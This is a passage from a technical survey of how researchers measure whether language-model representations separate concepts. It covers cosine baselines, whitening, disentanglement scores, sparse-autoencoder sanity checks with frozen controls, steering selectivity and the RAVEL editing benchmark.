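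The correction assumes that the errors for the two concepts are independent, but they are correlated if both differences of means use the same comparison examples. The error in the comparison average then enters both estimates and raises their cosine. If the groups are equal in size and the estimates are pure noise, the expected cosine is about 0.5. A large comparison set reduces this effect. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the comparison set's contribution to the variance of a difference of means is inversely proportional to the set's size.

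The split-half check gives a realistic ceiling for the cosine between two directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for the cost of missed cases with one for the cost of false alarms, and judges their cosine against the agreement between half-sample estimates of each. The ceiling has to come from the network under study. Varshney estimated a direction for refusing harmful requests in the Qwen model, then estimated it again after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits. The cosine between the two estimates was 0.965, compared with a half-sample agreement of 0.980 within the rounded model. This gap was more than twice the variation between random splits, so rounding had rotated the direction. With 8-bit weights, the cosine was 0.9999 and the test detected no rotation.

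The check detects only random error. In the tone and topic example, both halves would reproduce the misleading cosine of 0.98.

### What counts as a right angle?

A cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary rule multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products, but any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues defines a rule, uᵀMv, that can give different lengths and angles.

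The cosine between two concept directions can depend on a choice of coordinates that training leaves open. A language model computes the probability of each possible next word from the dot product of its final activation λ with a vector γ for that word, called its unembedding. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves these products unchanged. The model's predictions stay the same, but the cosines between concept directions generally change, unless A only rotates the space or scales it uniformly. For example, a suitable A could turn a 60-degree angle between two concept directions into a right angle.

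This matters more in some parts of the network than in others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* identifies the same freedom in queries and keys, the vectors that a model compares to decide which earlier tokens to use. Cosines between keys are therefore not properties of the function the model computes. Transforming queries and keys does not affect the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer, so this particular objection does not apply to overlaps measured there.

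Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes every such pair orthogonal. To estimate one, they assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, which leads to

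M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The assumption leaves m numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them by convention. Using this M is equivalent to whitening, which multiplies the unembeddings by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) so that they spread equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

They tested the method on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, estimating each direction from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". After whitening, most pairs of directions were nearly orthogonal, but those for related concepts, such as verb forms, formed visible groups. Ordinary cosines gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts before whitening and much less afterwards. In the language model Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did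 not reflect meaning, but the whitened ones did.

Low overlap after whitening is weak evidence that a network has learned to separate two concepts. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* shows that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. Joy and sadness became nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects also became nearly orthogonal, and the same geometry appeared with random, untrained unembeddings. This also weakens the case for treating near-zero causal inner products as a sign of approximate separability, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does.

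High overlaps after whitening are more informative, but they also need a control. The pairs "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" share a word, so their difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three word vectors were orthogonal and equally long. This could explain some of the grouping among verb forms.

Steering experiments give better evidence for the causal inner product. Multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a steering vector, which is added to the activation. In LLaMA-2, adding the vector for gender raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king". This result applies only to the final activation, and Park and colleagues leave open the extension to intermediate layers. SAEs for those layers usually rely on Euclidean geometry, because their training penalises the squared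 Euclidean distance between an activation and its reconstruction.

### Comparing layers of different widths

Raw cosines make wider layers look less entangled, because the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/m in a layer of width m. Multiplying the mean squared cosine by m removes this effect. The result averages one for random directions at any width, and is higher if concepts overlap more than chance would produce and lower if they overlap less. For the pentagon it is 2 × 0.375, or 0.75, so its directions overlap heavily but less than five random directions in a plane would on average.

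Suppose the mean squared cosine between concept directions is 0.002 in a layer of width 1,024 and 0.001 in a layer of width 4,096. Random directions would average about one over the width, so multiplying by the width gives the overlap relative to chance, which is 2.0 in the narrower layer and 4.1 in the wider one. The concepts overlap as much as random directions confined to 500 of the 1,024 dimensions in the narrower layer and 1,000 of the 4,096 in the wider one. If equally many concepts are active and their errors are independent, interference has half the variance in the wider layer, which matters to anyone who wants to read the concepts. But random directions would have reduced the variance to a quarter, so the concepts in the wider layer are not better separated relative to chance.

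With few labelled concepts, the corrected figure also varies by chance. For 27 random directions (351 pairs), its standard deviation is about 0.08. Estimation noise can distort it further. If N and ρ stay the same as the width grows, differences of means become less reliable and the concepts look more orthogonal. If the groups stay equally far apart per dimension, ρ² grows with m and reliability does not change. Varshney measured ρ at only one width, so a comparison of widths needs a split-half check in each network.

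The mean maximum absolute cosine has no equally simple correction, because its random baseline depends on the number of directions as well as the width. The standard dataset of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 directions at width 768 and a mean maximum of about 0.15, which is close to what random directions would give. At width 4,096, the same number of random directions would give about 0.065. Dividing each measured value by the value for equally many random directions at the same width therefore makes the comparison fair. For the pentagon, this gives 0.81 / 0.92 = 0.88.

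Capacity also depends on both the width m and the number of concepts d. For random directions it is roughly m/(m + d), so doubling both leaves it unchanged, while adding latents to an SAE's dictionary increases d and lowers it.

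## How is separation scored when the true concepts are known?

Researchers can check whether estimated directions belong to the right concepts only if they know each concept's true value on each input, because they labelled the inputs or generated the data. The angle between two directions does not provide this information. Most of the scores researchers use come from disentangled representation learning, where the aim is to train networks in which each coordinate of a representation follows one factor behind the data, such as the colour or position of an object in an image.

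### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee separating the true factors from unlabelled data alone. If a set of images is generated by several independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that mix the factors so that changing any one of them changes every output, yet the outputs have the same joint distribution as the original factors. A generator that starts from the mixed factors can therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method given only the images can't distinguish the two generators, so whatever representation it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

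The simplest case is two independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and standard normal. For other distributions, such as the uniform, a rotation would be detectable, but there is a nonlinear mixture that would not be. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

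The theorem leaves open whether existing methods favour the right solution on realistic data. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, each with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. The methods were all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers (ten here) and reconstructs it from them. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

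The researchers also could not pick out the good models without labels, because reconstruction error and similar quantities had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 81 percent of trials on the same dataset with a new seed, but in only 59 percent of trials on a different dataset.

Other theorems do guarantee recovery, but they require extra information or structure. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list results that use an additional observed variable, the order of observations in time, sparse dependencies between factors, or a restricted class of models. Many of these results relax one assumption by allowing the factors to be correlated.

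Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on a linear decoder and on sparsity. If two concepts are rarely active, rotating them turns an input with one active concept into an input with two active latents, so looking for the sparsest description tends to favor the original concepts. Concept values that are exactly zero on most inputs also have no density, so the impossibility theorem as stated doesn't cover them. Training an SAE may still fail to find the concepts, so the scores are needed to check whether it did.

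### Matching latents to concepts

The mean correlation coefficient measures how closely each concept corresponds to a latent of its own. Researchers compute the correlation, ignoring its sign, between every latent and every concept across a set of inputs. They then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total and average the correlations of the pairs:

(1/d) × (the sum over i of |corr(fᵢ, z of the latent paired with i)|).

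A score of one means that every concept can be read from a single latent after rescaling.

Mixed latents score too well if the concepts are correlated on the test inputs, a problem that a balanced test set avoids. For example, if one latent responds to twice the tone of a text plus its topic, and another to the tone plus twice the topic, the score is 0.89 when tone and topic are uncorrelated and equally variable. The same latents score 0.98 in the earlier example of cheerful science writing and gloomy sports writing, where tone and topic have a correlation of 0.8. Joshi and colleagues built artificial representations to isolate this effect, and found that the score of an entangled representation rose to 0.97 as the concepts became more correlated.

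A larger dictionary also raises the score expected by chance, because there are more latents to choose from. For latents unrelated to the concepts, Joshi and colleagues derive a score of order √(2 ln n/N), where n is the number of latents and N is the number of test inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.14 for 16,384 latents and 0.17 for a million. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the latent for each concept on one set of inputs and computing the correlation on another.

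### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

A single correlation can't show why a representation scores badly. One latent may respond to several concepts, one concept may be spread over several latents, or the information may be missing altogether. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) separates these failures. It adds two scores, explicitness and size, to three older ones, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

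The calculation starts with a probe that predicts each concept from all the latents. Researchers use the probe to build a table R, where Rᵢⱼ is latent i's share of the total importance in predicting concept j. The shares for each concept add up to one.

Disentanglement describes how exclusively a latent serves one concept. Dividing the importances of latent i by their total gives proportions Pᵢⱼ, and the latent's score is one minus the entropy of these proportions:

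Dᵢ = 1 + (the sum over j of Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ), with the logarithm to base d, the number of concepts.

A latent's score is one if the latent matters for a single concept and zero if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each latent by its total importance, so latents that the probe ignores don't count.

Completeness applies the same idea to a concept and describes how few latents the probe needs for it:

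Cⱼ = 1 + (the sum over i of Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ), with the logarithm to base n, the number of latents.

Informativeness is one minus the prediction error of a probe powerful enough to extract all the available information. Explicitness describes how simple the probe can be. To measure it, researchers train probes of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plot error against capacity. Explicitness is one minus the ratio of two areas: the area between this curve and a horizontal line at its lowest error, and the area of a reference triangle. The score is one if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error, and zero if the error falls in a straight line from that of a trivial guess to the best possible value.

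The example of two rotated concepts shows why a single score isn't enough. When tense and sentiment lie along orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the two neurons, both neurons are equally important for both concepts, so disentanglement and completeness, computed on the neurons, are zero. Informativeness and explicitness are one, because a linear probe recovers each concept exactly.

If there are as many latents as concepts, the probe is linear and all values are standardised, perfect scores on all four measures imply that each latent equals one concept apart from its sign. If only informativeness and explicitness are perfect, the latents may be any invertible linear mixture of the concepts. An SAE has far more latents than there are labelled concepts, so the first result doesn't directly apply to it.

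Disentanglement scores can also be misleading. In the tests of Joshi and colleagues, a representation that had lost nine of ten concepts still scored perfectly, while correctly separated representations scored lower if the concepts were correlated. When there were more latents than concepts, the score could be too high for entangled representations and too low for separated ones. The accuracy of a linear probe was less affected by correlated concepts and surplus latents, but it can't distinguish a separated representation from a linear mixture.

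### How the base of the logarithm changes the scores

Disentanglement scores are comparable only if they use the same number of labelled concepts, because that number is the base of the logarithm in the entropy. Suppose a latent has importance 0.9 for one concept and 0.1 for another. With two labelled concepts, the entropy is 0.47 and the disentanglement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If the researcher labels two more concepts for which the latent has no importance, the disentanglement rises to 0.77. With 100 labelled concepts it is 0.93, and even a latent that responds equally to two concepts scores 0.85.

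For completeness the base is the number of latents, which is a problem for anyone comparing dictionaries. If a concept is spread evenly over ten latents, the entropy is the logarithm of ten and

C = 1 − (ln 10)/(ln n).

A concept split into ten parts has a completeness of 0.76 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.83 in one of 1,048,576. In the larger dictionary, a concept could be split into 27 parts and still score 0.76. Comparing completeness across dictionary sizes can therefore hide an increase in splitting.

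Calculating n^(1 − C) for each concept separately avoids this. The result is the effective number of latents that share the concept, which is ten for both dictionaries in the example.

Not every source states the base of the logarithm. Eastwood and colleagues specify both bases as above. Mueller and colleagues, who found high disentanglement but low completeness in SAEs, leave the base out of their main formulas, but they built their code on Eastwood and colleagues' code. The base has a large effect on the scores. With natural logarithms and no further scaling, the latent with importances 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.67, and the concept spread over ten latents would have a completeness of −1.30.

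Explicitness can also rise with the number of coordinates. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders with 5 to 500 coordinates on images with seven known concepts. With 10 coordinates, informativeness was already 0.99 and explicitness was 0.72. With 500 coordinates, explicitness reached 0.93, mainly because a linear probe with more inputs has more parameters. The framework therefore reports size, the number of concepts divided by the number of coordinates, alongside the other scores.

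### Tests on data with known directions

Researchers can label a few concepts in a trained language model, but they can't list all of them or look up their true directions. With artificial activations, they can do both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench dataset has 16,384 concept directions in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 concepts are active at a time. Some concepts are active hundreds of times as often as others. About two thirds of the concepts form trees, in which a concept can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent is active at a time. The concepts are also weakly correlated.

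Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents on these data, because they assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. Their version of the mean correlation coefficient compares directions instead of activations. It pairs each latent's decoder direction with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosines of the 4,096 pairs. An SAE that found 4,096 directions perfectly would therefore score 1 while missing three quarters of the concepts.

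They also treat each latent as a detector of the concept whose direction it matches best. The F1 score combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present). Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, scored highest, at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information for better detection. Part of the gap may exist because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent concepts and each had a tuned threshold, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

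Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the true directions poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of concepts fixed, which forces the directions to overlap more. As expected, the other SAEs explained less variance at smaller widths, but matching pursuit SAEs explained more. Their recovery of the true directions also got worse, so they were using chance overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activations. Stronger correlations between concepts had a similar but milder effect on most types of SAE, improving reconstruction while making detection slightly worse.

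Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a much worse failure. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 independent concepts active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine with the nearest latent exceeded 0.8. When all concepts were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

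The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions from the same data. TopK activates exactly 20 latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves fewer other solutions for training to find. In a second version of the data, the frequency of the concepts varied from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four types explained about 0.71 of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent concepts, so all four types missed rare ones. The result of 3 in 3,200 therefore applies only to one type of SAE on one kind of data.

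### How the data and the matching rule affect the result

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only make recovery harder, because real concepts are correlated. Correlation probably does make recovery harder in a real layer, but a real layer is also much wider, which makes recovery easier. Their layer is unusually narrow for the number of active concepts, with 20 in 100 dimensions. Typical interference is therefore 0.45 by the earlier estimate of √(k/m), compared with 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model of width 2,304, it would be 0.26 even if 160 concepts were active at once.

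The matching rule matters at least as much. Korznikov and colleagues look for the latent nearest to each concept, so one latent can count for two concepts. With a cutoff of 0.8, this is possible only if the two concept directions have a cosine above 0.28. Allowing shared latents makes the rule more lenient than one-to-one matching, so it can't explain why so few directions were recovered. But the cutoff counts a cosine of 0.79 as a complete failure, although the nearest of 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.35.

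Averaging over concepts instead of latents can also change a score substantially. The SAE that finds 4,096 of the 16,384 SynthSAEBench directions perfectly has a one-to-one score of 1. Averaging each concept's cosine with its nearest latent gives the same SAE a score of 0.35, because the other 12,288 concepts have only chance matches of about 0.13.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench and reported the average maximum cosine between true and learned directions. At 20 active latents, it was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent), 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them to be the best of the types they tested, which included JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The two experiments used different scores and training procedures, so it isn't clear which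 difference reversed the order. A ranking of SAEs by recovery is hard to interpret without the matching rule.

### Random directions as a control

Researchers who study real language models have to rely on indirect evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much this evidence is worth by preventing SAEs from learning some of their parts. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents, and compared them with three controls of the same size:

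- In the frozen-decoder control, every latent keeps a random decoder direction, and only the rest of the SAE is trained.
- In the soft-frozen control, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen-encoder control, the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

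The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Single-latent detection is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the latent that best separates examples with and without a concept. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for one city, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. Its score is the average of how often the intended attribute, such as the country, changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

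| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detection, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detection, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The latents of the soft-frozen control were also nearly as easy to interpret as those of the fully trained SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 percent for the control. An SAE can therefore score well on several common tests even though its decoder directions have stayed close to random ones.

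Keeping decoder directions close to their random starting points still leaves a good deal of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, this is almost 30 times the typical overlap of two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but a partial match could be enough for editing and reconstruction. They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, single-latent detection from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

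The controls with a frozen decoder are also not fully random, because their encoders learn when each latent should be active. Detection and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for both. Its results are weaker, with only about 30 percent of its latents having descriptions that predicted their activity with an accuracy above 0.7.

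Some scores also look closer than they are because they don't start at zero. Guessing gives a detection score of 0.5, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 for causal editing, since it would fail on the intended attribute but leave all the others intact. In causal editing, the fully trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder 0.05 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls between 0.49 and 0.51, which mainly shows that none of the edits worked well.

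Training made the clearest difference to reconstruction. Across two types of SAE and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with frozen versions. They were significantly better at single-latent detection in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that training makes no difference. With five latents instead of one, the fully trained SAEs were 3 to 8 percent more accurate than the best control.

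Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap for each score separately. The controls need the same dictionary size as the SAE under test, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a labelled concept by chance.

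## Does changing one concept leave the others alone?

To find out whether two concepts are causally entangled, a researcher has to change one inside the network and measure what happens to the other. Testing a single pair reveals little about a layer that represents many concepts, so Mueller and colleagues steer every labelled concept in turn and record the effect on all of them.

### The intervention matrix

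The test needs a set of labelled concepts and one SAE latent for each. The researcher steers each latent in turn and measures the change in every concept. The results form a matrix in which entry Sᵢⱼ is the effect of steering latent i on concept j. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the others are side effects.

Mueller and colleagues measure these effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a probe assigns to the concept. An increase of one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The following matrix is invented:

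| Steered latent | Change in past tense | Change in positive sentiment | Change in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | +4.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive sentiment | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Science | +1.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Selectivity describes a latent. It divides the latent's intended effect by the sum of its side effects, ignoring signs:

selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / (the sum over j ≠ i of |Sᵢⱼ|).

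The past tense latent has a selectivity of 4/(0.5 + 0.5) = 4. The science latent has a selectivity of 1/(1.5 + 2.5) = 0.25, so its side effects add up to four times its intended effect.

Independence describes a concept. It compares the effect of the concept's own latent with the effects that all the other latents have on it:

independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / (the sum over j ≠ i of |Sⱼᵢ|).

For past tense this is 4/(1 + 1.5) = 1.6, well below the selectivity of the tense latent. Steering that latent hardly affects sentiment or science, but steering the sentiment or science latent does affect tense.

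Neither score has an upper limit. Both depend on how many concepts the researcher measures, because each additional concept adds a term to the denominator. A latent that changed every concept equally would have a selectivity of 0.5 with three concepts and 0.11 with ten. Because the formulas ignore signs, random measurement errors add up instead of cancelling. A low score can result from either a weak intended effect or large side effects, and only the full matrix shows which.

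### Steering in sentences with four labelled concepts

Mueller and colleagues generated text from a grammar that combines sentence templates with word lists, so that they would know the value of every concept. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set contains 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. The researchers could vary the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data from zero to one by including more sentences that had both.

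They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing either network, and trained several types of SAE on the activations. Besides TopK SAEs, they used ReLU SAEs, which penalise large latent values, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences. A fourth type, SpADE, activates latents according to the distance between the activation and a set of learned points.

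These SAEs scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness, two of the DCI-ES measures from the previous section. Most latents were informative about a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. For most types of SAE, a classifier improved little when given more than about ten latents. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single latent would leave other concepts alone but might have too little effect on its own.

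For each concept value, they picked the latent whose activation correlated best with it and set that latent to five times its highest value on the training data. They added back the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of steering. Probes at the network's last layer then measured the change in all 11 concept values. The selectivity sums leave out other values of the steered concept, since a text that becomes more scientific necessarily becomes less like news or fantasy.

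The table gives the mean selectivity for each type of SAE, with the score of the most selective latent in brackets.

| SAE type | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
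| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A latent with a selectivity of 0.84 has side effects that total 1.2 times its intended effect, and at a selectivity of 0.25 they total four times the intended effect. Even for the best latent in the table, with a selectivity of 1.29, they total 78 percent of the intended effect. Independence was similarly low, with means between 0.23 and 0.76.

The individual side effects are smaller than these totals suggest. Each sum has seven to nine terms, so at a selectivity of 0.25 the average side effect is about half the size of the intended effect. A completely unselective latent would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so steering was more selective than chance but still had substantial side effects. The sums also count some changes twice, because a latent that pushes a sentence towards the past tense also pushes it away from the present.

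Stronger correlation in the SAEs' training data did not consistently make steering less selective. When the correlation increased from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. The SAEs' confusion of correlated concepts therefore can't be the main cause of the side effects. The type of SAE had a clearer effect on selectivity, but the ones with ReLU were poor examples of ReLU SAEs because about half of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with 2 percent or less in the TopK SAEs.

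High disentanglement did not guarantee selective steering because the two depend on different parts of the SAE. Disentanglement describes the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, while steering uses the decoder directions. A latent can be active for exactly one concept even if its decoder direction affects several.

### Why effects that add up can still be side effects

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether latents interact. They steered two latents separately, added the two changes in a concept's log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of SAE they tested this way, at steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the latent's highest value.

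This is compatible with the low selectivity. In the invented matrix, if the effects of steering the sentiment and science latents are additive, steering both together should change positive sentiment by 3.0 − 2.5 = +0.5. The latents would not interact, but steering towards science would still undo most of the intended change in sentiment.

The reason is easiest to see for a concept that a linear readout v reads from the activation. Steering along two directions u₁ and u₂ with strengths a and b changes the reading by

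a(v · u₁) + b(v · u₂).

When the response is linear, the effects of steering along u₁ and u₂ add up, even if the two directions are identical. Additivity therefore tests whether the response is linear, not whether the concepts are separate. Steering one concept leaves the other unchanged only if the steered direction is orthogonal to the other concept's readout vector.

In a real network, the ReLU and TopK latents act on the middle layer, and several nonlinear layers separate it from the last layer, where the probes measure the effects. Additivity was not guaranteed across these layers, so their almost linear response is informative. Additivity was close to automatic for the sparse shift autoencoders, which act on the last layer itself. Two latents with the same decoder direction would also pass the additivity test, so it can't establish that latents act on separate subspaces, although Mueller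 and colleagues take additivity as evidence that they do.

Additive side effects are predictable, and if they are also proportional to steering strength, a researcher could cancel them by steering a second latent. In the invented matrix, steering the sentiment latent at five-sixths of its strength would cancel the science latent's effect on sentiment, though tense would still change.

An experiment with four concepts and a narrow artificial grammar can't show how common side effects are in ordinary text. It also measured side effects only as changes in probe readings, and the text a network writes may change less or differently. Faulty probes probably don't explain the effects, because on unsteered sentences each probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for the others. But setting a latent to five times its highest normal value produces activations unlike any in the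 probes' training data, and the probes may be less reliable on them.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Another possible explanation for the side effects is the choice of latents. Mueller and colleagues chose latents that were active when a concept was present in the input, but these may have little to do with how the network uses the concept in its output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured a latent's response to the input separately from its effect on the output.

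For each latent, the researchers first listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it acted directly on the network's output. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To calculate its output score, they gave the network the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered the latent strongly. They measured how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list increased, discounting the increase if that token's rank was low.

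Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and its 9-billion-parameter version, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. One latent in layer 8 was active on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering it moderately had no recognisable effect, and steering it strongly made the network repeat the word "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent sentences about hair.

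Selecting latents by output score made steering more effective. Without selection, the generated texts contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores above 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. This comparison is partly circular, because the selection and the evaluation use the same list of tokens.

AxBench, in which a language model grades steered texts for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, is a less circular test. On two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, steering with latents whose output scores were at least 0.1 earned 0.55 and 0.47. The claimed two- to threefold improvement compares these results with the original AxBench results for SAEs, which were 0.19 and 0.14. But when Arad and colleagues repeated the benchmark without selecting latents, they got 0.29 and 0.39, so selection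 itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07 on both layers.

A latent with a high output score controls its concept, but it may still affect others. Mueller and colleagues repeated their steering experiment with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the concept's probe at the last layer. The changes in log-odds were much larger, but selectivity was generally slightly lower.

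Another difficulty is that a concept's effect may be spread over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a probe's direction for the concept tended to steer about equally well, which suggests adding these partial representations of the concept to the selection.

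### Editing one fact about a city

The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for side effects on facts that a network has learned, judging them by the words the network produces. It covers five types of entity, such as cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. The attributes for cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method identifies part of the activation as representing a city's continent. Researchers run the network on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the value of that part. They then run the network on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the same part at the last token of "Paris" with the saved value. The edit has worked if the network now answers "Asia". They also insert the saved value into "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

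The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The disentangle score is the mean of the two. Korznikov and colleagues used the same design for the causal editing test on their frozen SAEs.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B, using only prompts that the network answered correctly before the edit. On entities not used in training, an SAE scored 48.6 percent and replacing the whole activation scored 40.5 percent. As in the causal editing test, an edit that did nothing would score about 50 percent, so the SAE was no better than leaving the network alone.

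The best method, multitask distributed alignment search, scored 60.1 percent on new entities and 65.6 percent on new prompts about familiar ones. It uses labelled examples to find a subspace that changes the target attribute when replaced, and its training penalises changes in the other attributes. Without that penalty, it scored 56.5 and 57.3 percent. Methods that replaced more dimensions generally changed the target attribute more often but preserved the others less well.

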